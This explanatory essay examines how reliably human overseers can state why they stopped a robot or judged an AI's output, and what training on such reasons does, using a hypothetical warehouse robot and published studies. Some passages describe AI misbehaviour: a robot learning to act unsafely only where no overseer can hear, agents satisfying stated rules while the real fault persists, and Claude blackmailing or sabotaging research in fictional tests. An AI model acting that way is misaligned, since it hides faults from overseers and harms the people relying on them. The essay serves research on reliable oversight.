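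With this method, leaving something out has the same effect as calling it irrelevant. If an overseer reacts to a wobbling wheel but boxes only the shelf, the program blurs the wheel and trains the agent to ignore it. The same thing happens when the stated reason is true but incomplete, as when an overseer reacts to both the wheel and the shelf but boxes only the shelf.

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) strengthened the earlier penalty on irrelevant features. Their training keeps the model's response small across a range of changes to the marked features, not just at the original image. The method made about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and it worked with only a fifth of the training examples marked.

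They also tested faulty marks. Shifting or misplacing the marked area lowered accuracy, but shrinking it did little harm, probably because a shrunken mark leaves some irrelevant features unpenalised, whereas a misplaced one can suppress features that matter. The quality of the marks mattered more than their number. An engineer who isn't sure whether sound matters should therefore leave it unmarked.

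### Asking which feature mattered

Robots can also ask for reasons directly. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving a simulated car and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible, such as speed or distance from other cars. Their program assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the difference:

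P(*f*) ∝ exp(*β* × *θ*<sub>f</sub> × *d*<sub>f</sub>)

Here *θ*<sub>f</sub> is how much the person cares about feature *f*, and *d*<sub>f</sub> is how much the two drives differ in it. *β* is high for people who reliably identify the right feature and 0 for people who answer at random. In a study, ten people chose the driving style learned with these extra questions over one learned from comparisons alone 74% of the time.

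Basu and colleagues simulated people who were less reliable than the program assumed. As the answers became more random, the results fell to the level of learning from comparisons alone. With this kind of error, asking for a reason may not help, but it does little harm.

Biased errors could mislead the robot more than random ones. Suppose two robot movements differ by one unit in both shelf distance and noise, and *β* is 1. If 70% of people blame the shelf and 30% blame the noise, the formula gives the shelf the higher weight, by ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. If errors are random and 46% blame the shelf and 54% the noise, noise gets the higher weight, by about 0.16. More answers would only make the robot more certain of each figure. People's choices could correct the error if the robot also asked them to compare a noisy robot far from the shelf with a quiet one close to it, but the program would treat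 the wrong reasons as evidence against those choices.

Letting simulated people answer "I don't know" improved the results. For one set of true preferences, the probability the program assigned to similar preferences rose from 0.6 to 0.8. This option helps when people realise that they are guessing, but an overseer who sincerely believes the shelf explanation has no reason to use it.

Newer versions ask about specific gaps in the robot's knowledge. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and then requests demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a user study in which some participants read a sentence naming that feature before choosing between robot movements. Such questions can save effort, but a robot can only name features it represents. A robot without a microphone would never ask about noise. If it asked about shelf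 distance instead, it might suggest a reason that overseers already give too often.

### Reasons in words

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added written reasons to the pairs of answers used to train chatbots. The chatbot learns to favour the preferred answer and to write the reason for the preference. On one dataset, a chatbot trained this way beat its original version about 60% of the time after 3,000 pairs, whereas training without reasons took 9,000 pairs to reach the same rate. Language models wrote the reasons, so the gain doesn't show that human explanations would help as much.

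Just and colleagues also trained chatbots on bad reasons and compared each with one trained on the original reasons. A chatbot trained on reasons shuffled between examples won less than 1% of the comparisons. One trained on reasons changed to mean the opposite won 10% and lost 87%.

The shuffled reasons differ in two ways from the random errors that did the least harm in the warehouse example. Just and colleagues shuffled all the reasons rather than 30%, and the chatbot had to learn to write them rather than count them, so it was practising text that had nothing to do with the question. The figures for shuffled and reversed reasons aren't directly comparable, because the shuffled reasons were detailed and the reversed ones general. The test also doesn't show whether bad reasons are worse than none, because neither chatbot was compared with one trained without reasons.

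In a more recent method, the stated reason has much more influence on what the model learns. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons of robot arm behaviour in which the arm handled the larger of two cubes in the preferred example. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, so a model could predict every choice from colour alone. Each comparison came with the stated reason that the chosen cube was larger.

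The method represents each movement as a list of numbers and splits this into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. Training makes the matching part account for the preference. In the stricter of two variants, the remainders of both movements must receive the same score, so only the stated reason can explain the choice.

Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. On the task of picking up the larger cube, accuracy was 54% for a model trained on that task's choices alone, 60% for one trained on two tasks without reasons, and 82% for the strict variant. The strict variant still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason.

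These are large gains, but a computer supplied the reasons, and in the cube test they were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable reasons. When a reason is wrong, the strict variant's constraint, which is meant to remove coincidences, removes the real cause. With the warehouse forms, the strict variant would have to explain 30 noise stops by shelf distance and treat the noise in those stops as making no difference.

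Another of their tests came slightly closer to using imperfect reasons. A program picked each reason at random, favouring whatever had contributed most to the preference, so some reasons named a minor contributor. The looser variant, which lets other features play some part, did better than the strict one in two tasks with swapped background colours (79% against 71%, and 90% against 76%). The looser method is therefore probably the better choice for a designer who doubts the reasons. But the program's errors still depended on what had contributed to the preference, and an overseer may instead name whatever is easy to see.

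In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had a person compare 350 pairs of simulated robot journeys, choosing the better journey in each pair and ticking reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". They trained a model to predict both the choices and the reasons, and gave the robot the model's score as an extra reward. The share of successful journeys rose from 67.5% to 77.5%.

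That comparison adds human preferences and human reasons at the same time. When Nayak and colleagues tested the components separately, a version that left out the reasons but penalized large or abrupt changes in the learned reward did about as well. The ticked reasons may make the model easier to inspect, but these results show little sign that they improved the robot's driving.

These experiments used correct reasons, reasons with random errors, deliberately corrupted reasons, or human reasons that nobody checked. None tested reasons that were sincere and plausible but biased towards a visible cue.

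### Training an agent to avoid stops

A designer can ignore the forms and train a model to predict interventions. Saunders and colleagues did this with their log of blocked actions, which contained no reasons. *MILE* (2025) models when people will intervene and what they will do, and uses that model to train the robot. Its predictions depend only on the robot's current situation, although people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. The model also assumes that people can accurately predict how the robot will behave.

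A robot that can predict people's corrections should not necessarily copy them. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to intervene when its progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. An agent that copied every correction would often replace a good action with a worse one.

If each stop also reduces the agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to remove whatever triggers stops. The warehouse robot might discover by trial and error that overseers stop it less often when it accelerates gently. It wouldn't need a microphone to learn this, because it records its own speed. Gentle acceleration might quiet the motor's worn bearing. The robot might also learn to accelerate hard only where no overseer can hear it. Both habits would reduce the number of stops, but the bearing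 would still be worn.

### Training an agent to satisfy stated reasons

An agent rewarded for satisfying the forms has a different incentive. Suppose the warehouse robot can prevent every shelf stop by taking wider routes around shelves, or every noise stop by accelerating gently. Each change causes as much delay as 50 stops.

| Change | Stops prevented, according to the biased forms | Stops prevented, according to the random forms | Stops actually prevented |
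|---|---|---|---|
| Wider routes | 70 | 46 | 40 |
| Gentle acceleration | 30 | 54 | 60 |

With the biased forms, wider routes seem worth the delay and gentle acceleration doesn't, so the agent chooses wider routes. It gains 20 points in training, but the wider routes prevent 40 stops and cause a delay as bad for the company as 50 stops. With the random forms, the agent chooses gentle acceleration, which prevents 60 stops and causes an equally bad delay. The mismatch rate is 30% in both cases, but only the biased forms lead the agent to the wrong choice.

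The robot that takes wider routes would look well trained. It would never come close to a shelf, so it would score perfectly on the rule engineers derived from the forms, and it would look careful in a silent recording. But overseers would still make the 60 stops caused by noise. If they then blamed speed and the engineers added a speed penalty, the robot could satisfy that rule too while the bearing continued to wear.

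An experiment with real users shows that agents respond selectively to the reasons people give. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had people compare clips from a simulated car race and say whether safety was the reason for their choice. Choices attributed to safety counted more. For example, an ordinary preference might train the reward model towards a 75% probability that the chosen clip is better, and a safety preference towards 100%. ​A 75% target corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the clips' scores, while a 100% target pushes the gap to be as large as possible.

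Kazantzidis and colleagues found that this could make the car safer in the way users named, such as by keeping it off the grass, but could also worsen its performance or other aspects of its safety. That trade-off is reasonable if users name the right danger, but if they name the wrong one, the agent may lose some protection against the danger that actually worried them.

Their method also limits the damage from a wrong reason, because the reason changes only how strongly a choice counts. The choice itself still determines which clip scores higher, so an overseer who sincerely blames the wrong hazard would exaggerate a real preference but not reverse it.

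### Training a model to explain decisions

Designers may also want the agent to give its own reasons, for example by predicting what an overseer would write after each stop. Suppose the 30 misattributed noise stops are the ones near a shelf, and compare three ways of explaining the 100 stops.

| How the model explains a stop | Matches the form | Names the true cause |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the shelf | 70 | 40 |
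| Always names the true cause | 70 | 100 |
| Names the shelf whenever one is near | 100 | 70 |

A model that is always right scores no better in training than one that always names the shelf. The model that reproduces the overseers' mistakes scores highest. Overseers would also find its explanations the most convincing, because they would have given the same ones themselves.

Some systems explain a rater's preference without access to the rater's reasoning. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a model that receives two answers and a label showing which one people preferred, and learns to write a justification for that label. The researchers then used it to write justifications for a million labelled examples and trained a reward model on them. These rationalizations may state good standards, but they are not evidence of why anyone preferred an answer.

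Even so, the quality of a model's reasons can affect what other models learn from it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a reason before choosing between two answers. In one example, a user is upset after a failed presentation. The reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic answer, but the reason it writes is that the answer has bullet points. A chatbot trained with this reward model could learn to write more bullet points instead of being kinder.

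Lai and colleagues compared two judges that chose correctly about equally often, 74.1% and 74.7% of the time on one benchmark. When the judges were correct, the first gave an unsound reason in 40.0% of cases and the second in 59.0%. The researchers then used each judge to train a chatbot. Both chatbots earned steadily rising rewards, but the one trained by the second judge became much worse on independent tests.

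This comparison involves only two judges, which differ in other ways too. It also depends on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them. For two of the three benchmarks, it wrote the reference reasons after being given the correct answer. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, which isn't surprising because it was graded against its own reference reasons.

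Lai and colleagues next rewarded judges only when both the choice and the reason matched the reference. Their larger model's rate of unsound reasons on the same benchmark was 29.2%, compared with 46.9% when training rewarded only correct choices. Chatbots trained by the improved judges also performed better, so the training seems to have changed more than the wording of the reasons. But a judge's giving the approved reason doesn't prove that it chose for that reason. The judge that mentions bullet points may be accurately reporting why it made its choice, and training could teach it to write about sympathy while the formatting still sways it.

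Researchers can test whether a stated reason is correct more easily with a reward model than with a human overseer, because a reward model can score two versions of an answer independently, while an overseer who judges the same stop twice will remember the first time. The method in *RewardExplainer* (2026) instructs a language model to remove the named feature from an answer while changing as little else as possible. If the named feature is bullet points, for example, and the reward model's score doesn't change when they are removed, they probably didn't matter. The test still depends on a clean edit, and the instructions allow the language model to give up when it can't make one.

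### Reasons written as guidance

A reason used in training doesn't have to explain anything that happened. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic trained its chatbot Claude on explanations of why some actions are better than others. They tested it in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

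One version of Claude behaved badly in 22% of these tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues then used examples in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. These examples were much less like the tests, yet three million tokens (short pieces of text) of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The wording of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

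In a separate experiment, a model was trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' motives as well as their actions. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Nobody had to remember a past decision to write this material. When a story states why its character refused to blackmail someone, the writer can't be mistaken, because the writer decides the character's motive. Such reasons can't be confabulations in the sense used for overseers, but they can still be bad guidance, and the model may learn to repeat them without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less.

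The experiment is limited evidence about reasons. The instructions that produced more ethical reasoning may also have improved the example answers in other ways. The training examples contained only the explanations Claude gave to users, so the results don't show that those explanations describe what later drives its behaviour. A chatbot in a written dilemma is also very different from a robot in a warehouse.

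A warehouse company could still train its robot on guidance of this kind, such as a rule that robots should keep half a metre from shelves because loads can swing. The rule doesn't depend on why overseers stopped the robot.

However, written guidance covers only dangers somebody has already thought of, and nobody has thought of the motor. The interventions are still useful for finding it, even when the stated reasons are unreliable. If the robot keeps the required distance and overseers still stop it 60% as often as before, the engineers know that something other than the shelves is causing most of the stops.

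## Tests of ways to obtain more accurate reasons

A company that wants to know why overseers stop its robots can change how it asks the overseers, or compare their answers with their behavior. Researchers have tested several ways of asking, mostly on people choosing between options or solving puzzles rather than supervising machines.

### A long interview about a short choice

*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated Johansson and colleagues' swap experiment and added a guided interview. Thirty students each chose one face from each of 15 pairs and explained up to six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. For two of the swaps, students looked at the substituted picture and said why they had chosen it. For the third, the experimenter handed over the substituted picture face down and interviewed the student for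 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

Students first had to imagine themselves back at the moment of choosing, hearing the question and seeing both faces again. The interviewer then asked what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never asked "why" or suggested answers. When students began to generalise or justify themselves, the interviewer brought them back to that moment.

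| When students identified the swap | After the interview (25 swaps) | After a plain "why" (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the picture | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| At the end, clearly and spontaneously | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| At the end, less clearly | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Never | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

Students therefore identified 80% of swaps after the interview and 33% without it. Elsewhere, the article reports 24 and 46 swaps instead of 25 and 48, but this barely changes the percentages.

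The immediate effect was smaller. After talking about their choice for at least 17 minutes, 17 of the 25 students turned over the wrong face and did not object. Most of the other detections came at the end of the experiment, when the choice discussed in the interview was easy to single out. Some students identified a picture because they remembered it as the one with all the questions.

### What the interview did not test

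To notice a swap, people have to remember the face they chose, but they don't have to know why they preferred it. Petitmengin and colleagues credit the detections to students' repeated recall of the pictures, and argue that because this recall worked, the students' descriptions of how they chose must also be reliable. But someone can remember a face and still be wrong about what made it attractive, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered "ocean-moon" without connecting it to their answer.

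The interview also helped some students more than others. Those who never noticed the swap had chosen based on the feeling each face gave them, while most of those who noticed had compared features such as eyes and hair. An overseer who stopped a robot because something felt wrong might therefore benefit least from such an interview.

One transcript shows a strength and a weakness of the method. A student who had chosen in two seconds claimed he had told himself that the second face would need something special to compete with the first. When the interviewer asked how he had said this to himself, he withdrew the claim and called his reaction "mostly a reflex". The question had led him to correct a report that was probably false. But he also described the order in which he had noticed the hair, skin, eyes and jaw, and the experiment could not confirm this. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest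 checking such descriptions against recordings of eye movements.

The interviewer knew which pictures had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that interviewers gave no hints about the faces, and argue that an interviewer who wants people to remember is only applying the method. But a long interview about one picture may itself make students suspect that something is odd about it. Marchant and colleagues found that people report more swaps when they trust the experimenter less, so the social situation matters too. The interview also differed from the plain question in its length, its wording and when students saw the picture, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these helped.

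Other researchers worry that such interviews change the memory. *An extended case study on the phenomenology of sequence-space synesthesia* likens the state the interviews induce to hypnosis and cites experiments in which people acquired false memories. *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview*, which concerns a closely related method, describes the result as a re-enactment rather than a full recovery of the original experience. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, accept that one person's report may be flawed if others take it at face value as objective knowledge of a mental process. An engineer reading an incident form usually has only one such report.

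Interviews about 100 stops would take 50 hours at half an hour each, so a company would probably reserve them for serious incidents. It could copy one feature of the interviews with almost no extra effort, by asking overseers for their account before showing them the incident screen.

### Asking sooner

*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) measured how delay affects people's memory of their own choices. When people saw a swapped face immediately after a face-recognition decision, they failed to object at the time in 32–35% of cases, compared with 68% after 48 hours. When questioned later, they still missed 39% of the delayed swaps and at most 6% of the immediate ones. The two delays come from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed.

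Reports can be incomplete even without a delay. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students add numbers in their heads, solve anagrams, choose between gambles and complete visual patterns. Most problems took less than a minute. Students either thought aloud as they worked or described their thoughts immediately afterwards. When they described their thoughts afterwards with only their answer in front of them, they made 25% to 74% fewer statements than when thinking aloud, depending on the task.

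In the addition task, students reported 82% fewer early steps but only 30% fewer final steps. Results were similar for the gambles, but not for the anagrams or visual patterns. An overseer might also remember the conclusion, "too close", but forget what first drew their attention to the robot.

Invention is harder to measure. When the experimenters showed the addition problem again, students made 13.3 statements on average, compared with 10.1 when thinking aloud. (The article's text describes this as a decrease, but its table shows an increase.) Russo and colleagues suspect that students were working out what they must have done, and advise against showing the problem again. But some of the extra statements may have been true, because people who are adding and talking at once may leave steps out, so the experiment doesn't show how often students invented steps.

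This advice conflicts with Newell and Shanks's requirement that people see the original cues again when they report what influenced them. Both positions have merit, because a recording can bring back a real memory or help create a false one. A company could ask for the reason twice. The first time, it would show a blank screen and an empty text field, which also avoids the problems of a menu. The second time, it would play the full recording, including sound. It should store the two answers separately, because if the person mentions the shelf only in the second answer, the idea may have come from the recording.

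Thinking aloud reduces forgetting but can change the decision. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on gambles but lowered it by 14 on addition. It also made people 22% slower on gambles and 44% slower on anagrams. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* found that thinking aloud affected people's speed but not their accuracy or which information they looked up. A slower decision by an overseer could lead to a collision, so it would be safer to let them press the button first and then say a few words into a microphone.

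### Asking what the overseer noticed

Asking "What did you notice just before you stopped the agent?" seems safer than asking "Why did you stop it?" because the first question doesn't ask for a causal explanation. Kane and colleagues describe a method based on this principle, Descriptive Experience Sampling, which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed. Participants carry a device that beeps at random moments, and at each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it. An interviewer later helps them clarify what they experienced, without asking what caused it.

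People may still partly guess when they give such reports. Kane and colleagues discuss a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people had to press a key on some trials and hold back on others. Participants reported more mind-wandering after the trials on which they should have held back, where mistakes are obvious. They seem to have based their reports partly on how the trial went. Similarly, an overseer who learns that the robot was about to hit a shelf may become more certain that they were watching the gap. The company should therefore ask the overseer before they learn what would have happened.

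Random beeps would also provide a baseline for what overseers mention after a stop. Suppose they mention the shelf after 70% of stops, but also at 65% of random moments when they let the robot continue. They then mostly watch the shelf whether or not they stop the robot, so mentioning it after a stop is weak evidence that it was the cause. If they mention the motor after 30% of stops but at only 2% of random moments, the motor is worth inspecting, even though they mention it less often than the shelf.

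The beeps interrupt people who are supposed to be watching a machine, and may also change what they attend to. In two of three studies that Kane and colleagues cite, people reported less mind-wandering if they were asked more frequently.

### When giving reasons makes judgements worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated at 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every attribute of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the other students' choices did.

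Wilson and Schooler conclude that analysing reasons can lead people to focus on poor criteria and base their choices on them. Rating many attributes made the options seem more alike, so a long checklist could also affect an overseer's judgement.

In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks offer other explanations for the jam result. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions, so they may have confused the tastes or forgotten them. They may also have matched their ratings to their written reasons to appear consistent. In an early version of the experiment, people who gave reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but only five people took part.

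Later work does not settle whether analysing reasons leads to worse choices. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that a changed attitude isn't necessarily worse, but argue that analysing reasons can have negative consequences. Newell and Shanks describe a test of almost 400 people that found no benefit from being distracted before making a complex choice. That result counts against the theory that unconscious thought makes better decisions, but the test did not repeat the jam study, in which writing down reasons caused the harm.

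Explaining a stop afterwards can't change that stop, but it may affect later ones. A company could measure this by requesting reasons after a random half of stops, then comparing how overseers treat the next few robots. If overseers who have just written "too close to the shelf" start stopping robots at greater distances from shelves, the request for reasons is changing their later decisions.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

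Keeping only the reasons overseers feel sure of would help a company if more confident reports were more accurate, but Rebouillat and colleagues found tentative evidence that they can be less accurate. If confidence instead depends on how plausible a reason seems, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested, this filter would favour the reasons overseers are most likely to give by mistake.

The warehouse forms illustrate the difference. Noise caused 60 of the 100 stops, but overseers blamed the shelf for 70, 30 of them wrongly. In the first hypothetical case, overseers feel sure of 90% of the shelf reasons, true or false, and half of the noise reasons. In the second, they feel sure of 90% of the true reasons and 40% of the false ones. In the third, shown in the last row of the table, the form accepts "I don't know", and overseers choose it for 12 of the 30 stops they would have misattributed and for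 four stops that the shelf did cause.

| Reasons the company keeps | Name the shelf | Name the noise | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Confident ones, if confidence follows plausibility | 63 | 15 | 35% |
| Confident ones, if confidence follows accuracy | 48 | 27 | 16% |
| All except "I don't know" | 54 | 30 | 21% |

These figures are invented, but they show that a filter can remove many errors and still leave the wrong cause, here the shelf, as the most common reason in every row. The discarded forms may be more useful, since noise caused 12 of the 16 stops that overseers could not explain. Engineers who investigated those stops first would probably find the motor sooner than those who relied on the totals.

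People only admit ignorance if the questioner accepts it. According to Petitmengin and colleagues, interviewees usually begin by saying that they don't remember anything, and the interviewer then helps them remember more. This may recover real memories, but it may also teach people that "I don't know" is the wrong answer. Hurried overseers may instead choose "I don't know" every time, so the form should ask for a few words about what they noticed even when they can't name a cause.

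### Setting criteria in advance

Overseers could also state their reasons before they have anything to justify. At the start of a shift, an overseer might write, "I will stop the robot if it comes within 40 centimetres of a shelf." Software can then compare this rule with everything the overseer does, including the times they don't stop the robot.

Suppose the robot comes within 40 centimetres of a shelf 50 times, and the overseer stops it 30 of those times. They also stop it ten times when it is further away. The 40-centimetre rule fails to describe 30 decisions: the 20 close passes they allowed and the ten distant stops. Engineers can see that something besides distance matters, even if the log doesn't record sound. They can't tell from this alone whether the overseer was reacting to another cue or had stopped paying attention.

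The evidence for this approach is indirect. Kellogg found that people reported their concept learning accurately when they had deliberately tested hypotheses, and an overseer applying a written rule is in a similar position. But the rule may change how the overseer decides. Wilson and Schooler's results suggest that people who have to name their criteria may give too much weight to the ones that are easy to name. An overseer who strictly followed the shelf rule would give accurate reasons but ignore the failing motor. The company should let overseers stop the robot for reasons the rules don't cover, and treat those stops as a sign that the rules are incomplete.

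### Replaying the scene without the stated cue

The most direct way to check a reason such as "too close to the shelf" is to show overseers the same scene with the robot further away and see whether they still stop it. Dahl and Waltzer's interviews apply the same idea to moral judgements, and *RewardExplainer* applies it to reward models.

For the warehouse robot, engineers would need four versions of the recording. They would show each version to a different, randomly chosen group of overseers, without mentioning the original reason, since people may try to be consistent with it. The results might look like this:

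| Version of the scene | Overseers who stop the robot |
|---|---|
| Original | 90% |
| Shelf further away, noise unchanged | 85% |
| Noise removed, shelf unchanged | 20% |
| Shelf further away and noise removed | 5% |

If removing a cue never makes anyone more likely to stop the robot, the share of the original stops that depended on it is:

(stops in the original − stops without the cue) / stops in the original

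This gives (90 − 85) / 90, or about 6%, for the shelf and (90 − 20) / 90, or about 78%, for the noise, so the stated reason is probably wrong.

The fourth version is needed because some overseers might stop the robot for either cue alone. Compared with that version, noise alone adds 80 stops per 100 overseers, the shelf alone adds 15, and both together add only 85. At least ten in every 100 overseers would therefore stop the robot for either cue. Removing just one cue is not a fair test for them, because they would still stop the robot for the other.

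Showing overseers the unedited recording also tests whether it captures what caused the live stop. If they rarely stop the robot when they watch it, the recording may lack that cause. A silent video of the noisy robot would probably lead to few stops, and engineers would learn that something was missing before they edited anything.

The number of viewings needed depends on how large a difference the engineers want to detect. About 25 viewings of each version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50%, but a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 700. Checking ten stops, with four versions of each stop and 25 viewings of each version, requires 1,000 viewings. At 30 seconds each, that is more than eight hours of overseers' time, not counting the editing. A simulator would reduce the editing work, if its robots looked and sounded realistic.

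As in any experiment that plants a cue, the result applies to the group, not to one overseer's stop. Engineers could show all four versions to the original overseer, but that person may remember the incident and may decide inconsistently. Repeating the test with many of that overseer's stops would give a better estimate of how often their reasons are wrong.

Some cues are also hard to remove without changing something else. If engineers reroute a real robot away from the shelf, its motor may strain less and sound different. Editing only the image avoids this but may make the scene look strange. People watching a recording know that nothing will break, so they may wait longer or look more carefully than they would during a shift.

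A cue can also pass the test without being what the overseer consciously acted on. Newell and Shanks give the example of someone who orders spinach because they believe it is healthy, having forgotten that their mother told them so in childhood. Without her advice they might have ordered something else, but their stated reason still fairly explains the decision. Similarly, the noise could show up as a cause in the replay even if it only made the gap seem alarming.

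Finally, the cause may be outside the recorded scene. An overseer who stopped the robot because they were tired, or because another robot had just swerved, may not stop it in any version of the recording the next morning. Engineers would have to show the swerve to a random half of the viewers before the replay to test its effect, and run the replay at the end of a shift to test for tiredness.
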